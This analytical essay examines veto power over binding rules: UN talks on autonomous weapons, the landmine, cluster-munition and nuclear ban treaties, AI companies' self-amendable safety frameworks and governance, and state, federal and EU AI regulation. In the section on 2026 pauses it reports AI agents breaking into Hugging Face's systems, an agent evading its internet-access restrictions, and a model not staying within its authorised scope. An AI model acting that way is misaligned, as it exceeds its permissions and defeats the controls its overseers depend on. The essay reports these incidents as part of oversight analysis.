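| Measure of support | States |
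|---|---|
| Voted in October for a UN resolution calling for negotiations | 163 |
| Support a binding instrument, by the campaign Stop Killer Robots' count | 130 |
| Spoke for a treaty at the conference, by the same campaign's count | More than 95 |

The figure of 130 comes from *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), which also quotes the campaign's estimate that about a dozen states were opposed. Five states voted against the UN resolution: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons*, 2026). Nine abstained, including China, which says it favours a binding instrument once conditions are ripe. Washington had offered a five-year process towards a non-binding text, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* ("Countries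 Face the Challenge of Regulating 'Killer Robots'").

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed during the week. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. A clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening objectors had put every important part of it in square brackets, which mark wording that is not agreed. The majority kept making concessions through Friday night, and the protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the draft still proposed to negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the draft no longer included the prohibitions and restrictions.

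Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, confirmed that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The two main opponents were Russia and the United States. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia deliberately obstructed the talks while American delegates looked for wording that everyone could accept, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* ("The Killer Robots Are Already Here"), a Romanian report based on the Guardian story.

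The same report lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that are developing such weapons and preferred a non-binding agreement. It also says that European and NATO states supported a protocol or were open to one, so the position of some of these governments is unclear. The consensus rule meant they did not have to clarify it. Russia's objection was enough to stop the protocol, so a government with private doubts could support the majority without risking being bound by it.

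The experts have 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 they will recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol (Anews). This is some progress on the 2023 mandate, which covered only elements of an instrument. But the new mandate does not guarantee a treaty or any prohibition, and the final decision will again require consensus. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, was right that the path to binding rules is "still open", but Russia and the United States narrowed it in 2026 and can just as easily close it in 2028.

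### Three treaties made elsewhere

Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Amnesty recommended this in 2021, citing earlier treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. The UN General Assembly is another possibility because it can start negotiations by a vote that no state can veto.

The landmine treaty followed a 1996 CCW conference that restricted antipersonnel mines but did not ban them. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within fourteen months to sign a complete ban. They negotiated it in Oslo in September 1997 under a rule that allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. The United States asked for changes including an exception for Korea and a nine-year delay. Under a consensus rule it could have blocked the treaty until the others agreed, but in Oslo they refused,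 and it did not join the 122 states that signed in December.

The United States still changed its behavior. It had stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992, before the treaty. Outside monitors know of only one use by its forces between 1992 and 2024, in Afghanistan in 2002. In 2014 Barack Obama limited their use to the Korean peninsula, bringing American policy close to the treaty's terms. Adam Bower argues in his 2017 book *Norms without the Great Powers* that the ban influenced even the great powers that stayed out. Legal trade in the mines has almost ended, partly because most former buyers have joined the treaty. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013.

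This restraint was easy to reverse. Donald Trump lifted Obama's limit on landmines in 2020, Biden restored it in 2022, and in November 2024 Biden approved sending mines to Ukraine. Russia, which also stayed out of the treaty, has laid huge numbers of mines across Ukraine since 2022. Recorded casualties worldwide rose above 6,000 in 2024.

Norway used the Canadian method for cluster munitions, which scatter bomblets and leave some unexploded. It started separate talks after the CCW failed to agree on a mandate in 2006, and 107 states adopted a ban in Dublin in 2008. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel stayed out of the treaty and then supported a weaker CCW protocol that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. In 2011 about fifty states, many of them members of the new treaty, blocked the protocol because it would have made the newer weapons look acceptable.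 They protected the stricter ban by using the same consensus rule that had earlier protected the strong states' freedom.

Textron, the last American company to make cluster bombs, stopped in 2016, citing falling orders and the political climate. Many banks and pension funds in member states would no longer invest in producers. Yet in 2023 the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine, and allies that had banned them, such as Britain and Canada, objected only mildly.

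The UN General Assembly opened talks on a nuclear weapons ban in 2017 over the objections of most nuclear-armed states. States adopted the treaty that July by 122 votes to 1, with one abstention. More than seventy states have joined, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states and no member of NATO has. Some investors have stopped investing in companies that make nuclear weapons. The weapons policies of the nine have moved away from disarmament, and China's arsenal has more than doubled since the vote.

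| Treaty | Members in 2026 | Main states outside | Effect on them | Withdrawals since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipersonnel mines, 1997 | About 160 | United States, Russia, China, India | Less trade, little American use | Five |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | About 110 | United States, Russia, China, India, Israel | Less production and investment, but wide use in Ukraine | One |
| Nuclear weapons, 2017 | Over 70 | All nine nuclear states, all of NATO | Very little | None |

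### Members who left

Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, the first state to do so. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty that December, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia and feared that it would invade them as it had invaded Ukraine. They argued that they could not give up a defensive weapon that Russia was free to use. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the landmine treaty.

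The ban still applies to about 160 other states. Leaving took time and exposed the five governments to criticism, since each had to get a law through parliament, notify the UN and wait six months. Under the treaty, a state's withdrawal cannot take effect while that state is fighting a war. Ukraine, a member, instead announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, which the text does not allow.

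The majority in Geneva could have walked out and started its own talks, but it spent a whole night weakening its proposal to keep Russia and the United States involved. It seems to have feared that new rules would be worth little without them, in which case their refusal to join would have as much effect as a veto.

### When outsiders follow a rule

A simple calculation explains why some outsiders follow a weapons ban and some members leave it. Suppose that using the banned weapon harms a state by 5, through lost sales, angry voters and strained alliances. If the weapon is worth 3 to its defence, the state will avoid it whether or not it has signed the treaty. If a hostile neighbour raises that value to 8, the state will use the weapon if it is an outsider and leave the treaty if it is a member. American landmine policy fits the first case, because the United States had other weapons and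 no threatened land border. Finland and Poland moved from the first case to the second. For nuclear states, the weapon's value far exceeds any penalty that seventy mostly small states can impose.

How much a rule hurts outsiders depends on what its members control. Landmine producers lost most of their customers, and the EU could threaten American exports in the dispute over steel. The members of the nuclear ban have little that the nuclear states need. The sceptics are therefore partly right, because a rule without the strongest states works only when others have some power over them. But the landmine ban itself organised that power, by getting buyers who had each decided alone before 1997 to all stop together.

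In Weingast's model, breaches must also be visible. A landmine is physical evidence of a breach, and a tariff is public. An autonomous drone may look the same as one with a human operator, and public information often does not show how much control people had over a particular attack (Anews). Armies in Ukraine and elsewhere also find autonomous weapons increasingly valuable. A treaty made outside the CCW would therefore probably restrain Russia and the United States less than the landmine ban restrained the United States before 2022. It could do more among the hundred or so states that want it, especially if they refused to buy weapons that attack people without human approval. Their orders matter to companies in the countries that stayed out.

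## Safety rules that AI companies write and can change themselves

An AI company can change its own safety framework, whereas a government needs the agreement of other governments to change a weapons treaty. A safety framework is a company's published rules on which dangers require which safeguards before it trains or releases a model. The best-known frameworks belong to two frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has had a Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published its Preparedness Framework three months later.

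A company's power to amend its own safety rule works like a veto, because the company can stop the rule from applying just when following it would hurt the company. In one respect this power is stronger than a president's veto, which cannot remove an existing law. The company is, in Tsebelis's terms, the only veto player, so it can change the rule whenever its interests change.

Staff, customers and politicians may still object when a company changes a rule. A company will tend to keep a rule for as long as following it hurts the company less than changing it would. Years of compliance with an easy rule are therefore weak evidence that a company will stick to its rules, and it is more useful to look at what happened when a rule became a burden.

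### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy set out AI Safety Levels, which required certain safeguards at each level of capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which required a temporary pause in training "if our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures".

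The board could always amend the policy, including this promise, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, but it did not need the trust's consent. Anthropic also warned in earlier versions that it might lower its requirements if other developers were not taking similar precautions.

Anthropic first used this power in small ways, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late. The new version of its rules extended the testing interval from three months to six, to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed a security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who steals a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that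 standard. Anthropic called the amendment minor, but the timing suggests that it might have had trouble meeting the old requirement.

By early 2026 the bigger commitments were closer to taking effect. On 10 February Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but it admitted that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a written case about the model's risks, but not to pause. Two weeks later Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy, which was completely rewritten and no longer included the general promise to pause.

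| | Versions 1.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.0 and later |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready for the next level | Anthropic must pause | No general duty to pause |
| Rivals take fewer precautions | Anthropic may lower its requirements | No promise to pause without a significant lead |
| Future safeguards | Requirements for each level | Goals in a public roadmap, which Anthropic can revise |
| Reporting | Reports on a model's capabilities | Risk reports on all deployed models, with some outside review |

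The condition about a significant lead comes from Semafor's report on the change in February 2026. Anthropic attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost reported. It argued that if one careful company stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) also presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked since 2023 and make its decisions more transparent.

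The argument about competition is a good reason to replace an unconditional promise to pause with a promise to pause whenever rivals do. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a pause costs Anthropic 10 in lost business. Anthropic values the resulting reduction in danger at 4 if its rivals carry on and at 15 if they stop too. It therefore loses 6 by pausing alone but gains 5 by pausing with them. Anthropic's actual condition, however, is that it has a significant lead. A company with such a lead loses little business by pausing, so the promise still applies mainly in the cases where keeping it costs the company least.

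The calculation also treats rivals' behaviour as fixed. According to GovAI, safety frameworks such as Anthropic's became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, claims that other companies adopt its safety practices after losing job candidates who prefer those practices. Rivals that copy Anthropic's stronger practices may also copy its weaker promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises worthless.

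Anthropic had nevertheless reserved the right to make the change, and no one can now cite a decision not to pause as a breach of the policy. A lawful veto can hide a breach in the same way. Staff can report violations of the policy through a procedure that Anthropic expanded that same month, but they cannot use it to enforce a promise that the policy no longer contains.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached its ninth version, 3.4, by 8 July. Some later changes added checks. Since April, the trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic's choice of reviewers needs the trust's approval.

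Anthropic still sets the goals in the roadmap and decides whether it has met them. One goal was to find weaknesses in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, judging by its own comparison.

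### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI wrote an exception for competition into its safety framework in advance. The framework sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. The Decoder explains that OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical model. The original framework, from December 2023, barred the release of models above a certain level of risk, whatever competitors did. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards".

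OpenAI attached four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had changed, admit publicly that it was making an adjustment, check that this did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks from technology. The same update also stopped requiring tests of whether models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy.

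An internal safety group advises on whether safeguards are sufficient, but management makes the final decision. OpenAI would therefore decide for itself whether it had met all four conditions, and outsiders could easily check only the public admission. The fourth condition sets a minimum that depends on the competitor's safeguards. If safeguards could be scored out of 100 and a competitor released a model at 40, this condition would let OpenAI go from 80 to 41.

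The third condition is harder to meet for loss of control than for misuse, so competition is a much better excuse for weak protection against misuse. Suppose the rival's model creates a 10 per cent chance of disaster, and OpenAI's model, with weaker safeguards, a 3 per cent chance. If the danger is that criminals misuse a model, OpenAI's may add little to what they can already do with the rival's, so the total stays close to 10 per cent. If the danger is that a developer loses control of its own model, the two risks are largely separate, and the total rises to about 1 − 0.9 × 0.97, or 12.7 per cent.

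OpenAI's approach has an advantage over a later amendment, because it announces the exception and its conditions before anyone needs them. But OpenAI can amend the conditions too. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about its legal duties, says the company will keep using and developing the Preparedness Framework, including where its practices go beyond the law. OpenAI can change the practices that go beyond the law more easily on its own than those the law requires.

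### The pauses of 2026

Both companies slowed down in 2026 even though it put them at some disadvantage, which is hard to explain if they drop their safety rules whenever the rules become a burden. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused the training of frontier models and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the break-in and early evidence that a model called Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks.

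OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in training aimed at deployment, and a longer hold on its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, and two days later it began releasing the model with its strongest hacking abilities restricted. This episode is the best evidence that a self-written rule can restrain a company, because the threshold existed before the model did and OpenAI slowed down when the model came near it. But OpenAI also decided when its safeguards were good enough to continue.

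OpenAI stopped again after 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around the restrictions on its internet access. It ended that run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. Before restarting, it required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap and to do more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It also decided not to resume training the model involved.

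Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, wrote on 30 November that the September pause had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage (The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*). Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI kept to its conditions. On 1 December it was still unclear whether the pause had ended (Webtekno's Turkish report *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, "OpenAI Backs Anthropic's Call to 'Slow Down AI'").

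OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI could later decide to release the model based on its own tests.

Anthropic announced its own slowdown on 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading. It moved the early training of its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones. Amodei called the delay a precaution, not a response to an incident. Anthropic will review it in January and extend it if the company is dissatisfied with its own progress, according to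 Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* ("Anthropic Has Slowed the Development of Its New AI Models").

Anthropic did not say that its policy required this delay. Since version 3.1 the policy has stated that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks fit, and Anthropic paused nine months after giving up its promise to do so. Its judgement at the time evidently mattered more than the text, which is reassuring only while that judgement is cautious. Both companies also had outside reasons for caution in late 2026, after months of publicity about models that broke into other organisations' systems. A pause in a quieter year, with a rival pulling ahead, would be stronger evidence.

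Altman and Brockman want shared standards so that careful companies do not fall behind. Such standards would help with the problem in the earlier calculation, where a company benefits from pausing only if its rivals pause too, but each company would have to know what the others were doing. OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. According to Webtekno, outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures because OpenAI calculated them from its own private code.

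### OpenAI's board and foundation

A company's managers would find its safety rules harder to change if somebody above them could refuse the change. OpenAI had such a body in November 2023, because the board of its original nonprofit still controlled the business and had no duty to increase investors' profits. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that it had lost confidence in him. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* describes how Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable shares, campaigned for his return. Almost all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Five days after his dismissal Altman was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

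This fits Lassalle's theory well. The board had the written power to dismiss Altman, but staff and investors could have left it in charge of an empty company. However, a law firm that OpenAI hired concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal had not arisen from concerns about product safety, so the episode did not test a safety rule.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, can intervene to protect charitable assets. After talks with them, OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025. A restructuring in October 2025 turned the business into a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares and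 the power to appoint and remove all the company's directors.

The attorneys general attached conditions. On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The foundation's safety and security committee can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making major changes to its governance.

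OpenAI cannot rewrite these conditions on its own, as it can the Preparedness Framework. But apart from Kolter, the same people sat on both boards at the start, and the conditions require only that at least two of the foundation's directors be outside the company's board within a year. The two boards are therefore unlikely to disagree often. OpenAI presented the September pause as the company's own decision, so we cannot tell from it whether the committee would stop a release that management wanted.

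### Anthropic's trust

After Altman's dismissal, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there. According to TIME, he told them it could not. Anthropic's equivalent of the foundation is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic says the trust's five trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock that carries no right to profits but lets it elect and remove some of the directors. When Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan joined the board, Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees now formed a majority. The trust cannot directly dismiss Anthropic's chief executive (NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*), so it would have to persuade or replace directors.

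Anthropic's seven co-founders also have voting power through a company they own. According to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public, that company has 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose.

The trust's majority may also depend on the founders. According to *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, an article on the news aggregator Head Topics, the trust elects three directors and the other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee must consent to that director's appointment or removal, and the founders will probably control the committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, is to sit on it, according to a Reuters report in The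 Standard, *Who controls powerful AI?*. If this account is right, the founders have a veto over the seat that gives the trust the four votes it would need to replace the chief executive.

Stockholders can also change the trust itself. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes three ways to amend it. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders, or with the directors until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A supermajority of stockholders could also amend the trust without the trustees' consent, as a "failsafe" against them. The required supermajority grows over time, on the reasoning that the commitment should become firmer as the technology becomes more powerful.

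Anthropic made these rules before it sold shares to the public. If they still apply, and if the founders' 50.1 per cent of the votes counts towards the supermajority, outside investors could not abolish the trust against the founders' wishes with only 49.9 per cent. The founders could not abolish it alone either. If the threshold were 75 per cent, for example, they would need about half of the remaining votes. The trust's best protection against investors would be the votes of the founders, who include the two top executives of the company it oversees.

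## How much say AI companies keep over public regulation

A company can amend its own safety framework but has no vote in a legislature. It may still keep some control over a public rule, and how much depends partly on whether it can refuse the rule, change it, or choose who checks its compliance, and whether anyone else can stop it from releasing a model. A company that can refuse or change a rule has something close to a veto. One that can only choose its inspector has less control, though it may get a similar result if the inspector hopes for repeat business.

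### Newsom's veto of SB 1047

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that it regulated models by their size rather than by how dangerous their uses were.

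Newsom held the veto, and the bill would not have limited his powers. If he had signed it, the companies could have sued or left the state, but they could not have kept it from becoming law. The legislature could have overridden his veto with two-thirds of each house, but that was unlikely because an override needed 54 of the 80 Assembly members and fewer than 50 had voted for the bill.

The companies had influence. Aguirre (2024), in *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047*, argued that their "furious lobbying" could only mean that they wanted to be accountable to no one, since the bill mostly held them to safety tests they had already promised. Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for the bill. But a company may be willing to run tests and still not want to face lawsuits over them. The industry was also divided. Anthropic wrote that the amended bill's benefits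 probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported it.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it but does not require an outside audit. The companies failed to keep California from regulating them, though the law requires less than the bill they had fought.

A federal measure also became milder in 2026. President Trump planned to sign an executive order in late May that would have given the government 90 days to review the most capable models before release. According to a consultant cited in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, Trump delayed it after objections from the industry, including David Sacks, his former AI adviser. Under the order he signed on 2 June, the government asks for only about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier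 version of AI executive order* (2026). The companies could not have blocked either version, and one consultant's account does not prove that they caused the change.

The terms of this review are in a voluntary framework that the administration kept confidential. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it. Without the text, outsiders can't tell how much control the companies gave up.

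Officials can also pressure companies. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*, the administration intervened twice in the summer of 2026 to restrict or delay access to new models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A company may find a voluntary request hard to refuse if it expects officials to act anyway.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence leaves companies more control than any other public arrangement made in 2026. Trump signed it on 29 September with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

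The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces much of the accord's text. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It will also work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

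Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government does not appoint the auditor or prescribe a testing method. The companies will meet to agree on standards themselves. Only a company's own management or board would decide whether a bad audit should delay a release. The accord concedes that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but it sets no date for doing so.

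The accord could still have some effect because six competitors have made the same promises in public, and it is easy to see whether a company has appointed a committee or an auditor. In Weingast's model, a visible breach helps others act together. But it is much harder to see whether controls are "robust", and the signatories have not agreed on any penalty.

Earlier experience with such promises is discouraging. American chemical companies started a programme called Responsible Care after the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. For its first decade or so, the programme had no outside audits or penalties. The management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical companies. This does not prove that joining made them worse, but the programme's good name evidently did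 not depend on each member's behaviour. The AI companies have more reason to watch one another because there are only six of them.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor in California

California passed two laws in 2026 that regulate the people who check AI systems. The first covers independent verification organisations, which are private bodies with expertise in assessing AI risks. By 2028 a state agency must take steps to select and regulate them, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The agency will also set up working groups to advise on standards, and each organisation will report to the agency every year.

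The state therefore decides who may carry the official title, but a company can decline an assessment altogether. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. An earlier version gave companies a strong reason to take part. As of April 2025, the bill would have made developers immune from lawsuits over harm caused by a model that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A company with a choice of certifiers could have picked the most lenient one to get immunity. The digest of the final law includes no such immunity, so companies have less to gain from a lenient assessor, but also less reason to be assessed at all.

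The second law is AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier version banned auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bans them from seeking or accepting such a job while they take part in the audit. It adds a general ban on audits by anyone whose financial or other ties would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The state can investigate complaints and strike an auditor off the register.

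The digests of the two laws include no provision for assigning auditors to companies or paying auditors from a public fund. According to the digests, an auditor must give its report to the company it audited. In a voluntary system, the company will presumably choose and pay its auditor.

A recent investigation shows how an evaluator can come to depend on a company that pays it no fee. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the site of Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, METR used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI and did some of the work with a model from the same family as the one involved in the attack. METR still published embarrassing findings, but a small organisation that needs this much help from a company may hesitate to publish a second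 critical report.

Better evidence comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in 2013 by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who reported that only 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for airborne particles. According to independent measurements, 59 per cent did. For some plants, the experiment assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant that broke the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

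The experiment changed the auditors' selection, pay and supervision together, so it cannot show which mattered most. AI audits are also harder to repeat than smoke measurements. But rules about auditors' expertise, such as those in SB 813, would not have solved the problem in Gujarat, where the auditors knew how to measure smoke but reported false figures.

### Duties that a company partly writes itself

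SB 53 binds companies more firmly, because large developers must publish a safety framework. A developer that fails to follow its framework now violates state law and faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the company writes the framework itself and can weaken it later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore have avoided a penalty for breaking a promise to pause by removing the promise from its framework first.

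Illinois passed its own frontier AI law, SB 315, in 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says Anthropic supported it and lists it with SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as transparency legislation. OpenAI wants Congress to build on the same three laws. Its proposal would require large developers to "retain an independent third party" every year to audit their compliance, so the companies would have to accept an audit but would hire the auditor themselves.

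### The European code and the law behind it

The European Union lets companies decline a code of practice, but they must still meet the duties it explains. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document the models and respect copyright law. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. Independent experts drafted the code after consulting about a thousand companies, researchers and campaign groups.

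A company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code went beyond the Act. It must still comply with the Act and has to show that it does in some other way.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model or appoint experts to test it, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

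Companies that follow the code usually choose their own outside evaluators, but choosing a lenient one helps a company less when the Commission can send another. The Act does not require companies to get approval before releasing a model, so the Commission would normally act after release. That may be too late if the model's code and weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are public and criminals have already copied them.

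A company can also exit by keeping a product out of Europe. Meta did this in 2024 with models that could process images, blaming unpredictable regulation, but exit means giving up a large market. Companies that stay can try to influence the details of the rules. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, notes that the Act leaves technical standards to private bodies whose members come mostly from industry.

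### OpenAI's evaluator without a veto

The heads of three leading AI companies proposed American regulations in the summer of 2026. They agreed that outsiders should test the most capable models, but disagreed about who should decide what happens after a bad result.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published the day Trump signed his executive order, argues that governments should determine the rules rather than "private companies acting alone". It would give the main role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department. Once CAISI had enough staff and computers, the most capable models would have to be evaluated there before public release.

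CAISI could recommend safeguards but not "approve or block deployments". The company would publish the findings and explain its response, then decide for itself whether to deploy. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, for lack of staff or any other reason, the company could release the model without penalty.

This deadline determines who benefits from government inaction. Suppose companies submit ten models in a year and CAISI has time to evaluate six. Under OpenAI's rule, the other four would reach the public without an evaluation. If the law instead made models wait, the companies would want CAISI to have more staff, and might lobby Congress to pay for them. OpenAI's deadline would do the opposite of the 60-day limit on wars, because it would let the company release its model when the government does nothing.

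A new agency with the power to block releases might delay a useful model through ignorance, or a president might use that power against a company he disliked. Even without that power, publishing bad results would put pressure on a developer, and OpenAI's blueprint would ban unevaluated models from government systems. But neither measure would stop a company that thought a release was worth the criticism. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the blueprint, contrasts it with a framework under which the government can block or reverse a release.

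OpenAI also wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks. This would spare companies from meeting several sets of rules, but if the federal law turned out to be too weak, only Congress could tighten it.

### Amodei's comparison with aircraft

Anthropic's Dario Amodei would give the government the power that OpenAI withholds. He compares advanced AI to cars, drugs and aircraft, which bring large benefits but can kill many people if their makers are careless. His model is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft before they carry passengers.

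Under Amodei's plan, every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would undergo tests in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could block a release if the tests revealed an unacceptable risk. Its power would cover only these four areas, with safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. A company could not refuse the tests, but it might have a say in who runs them. Amodei would accept either a government agency or private testers that the government authorises and inspects, and he does not settle who would choose among the private testers.

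Amodei had opposed such rules a few years earlier. He argues that nobody in 2023 or 2024 knew which dangers would appear or how to test for them, so a detailed law would probably have missed the worst ones. This is a fair reason to wait, but a company can give it at any time, because the next danger is always uncertain.

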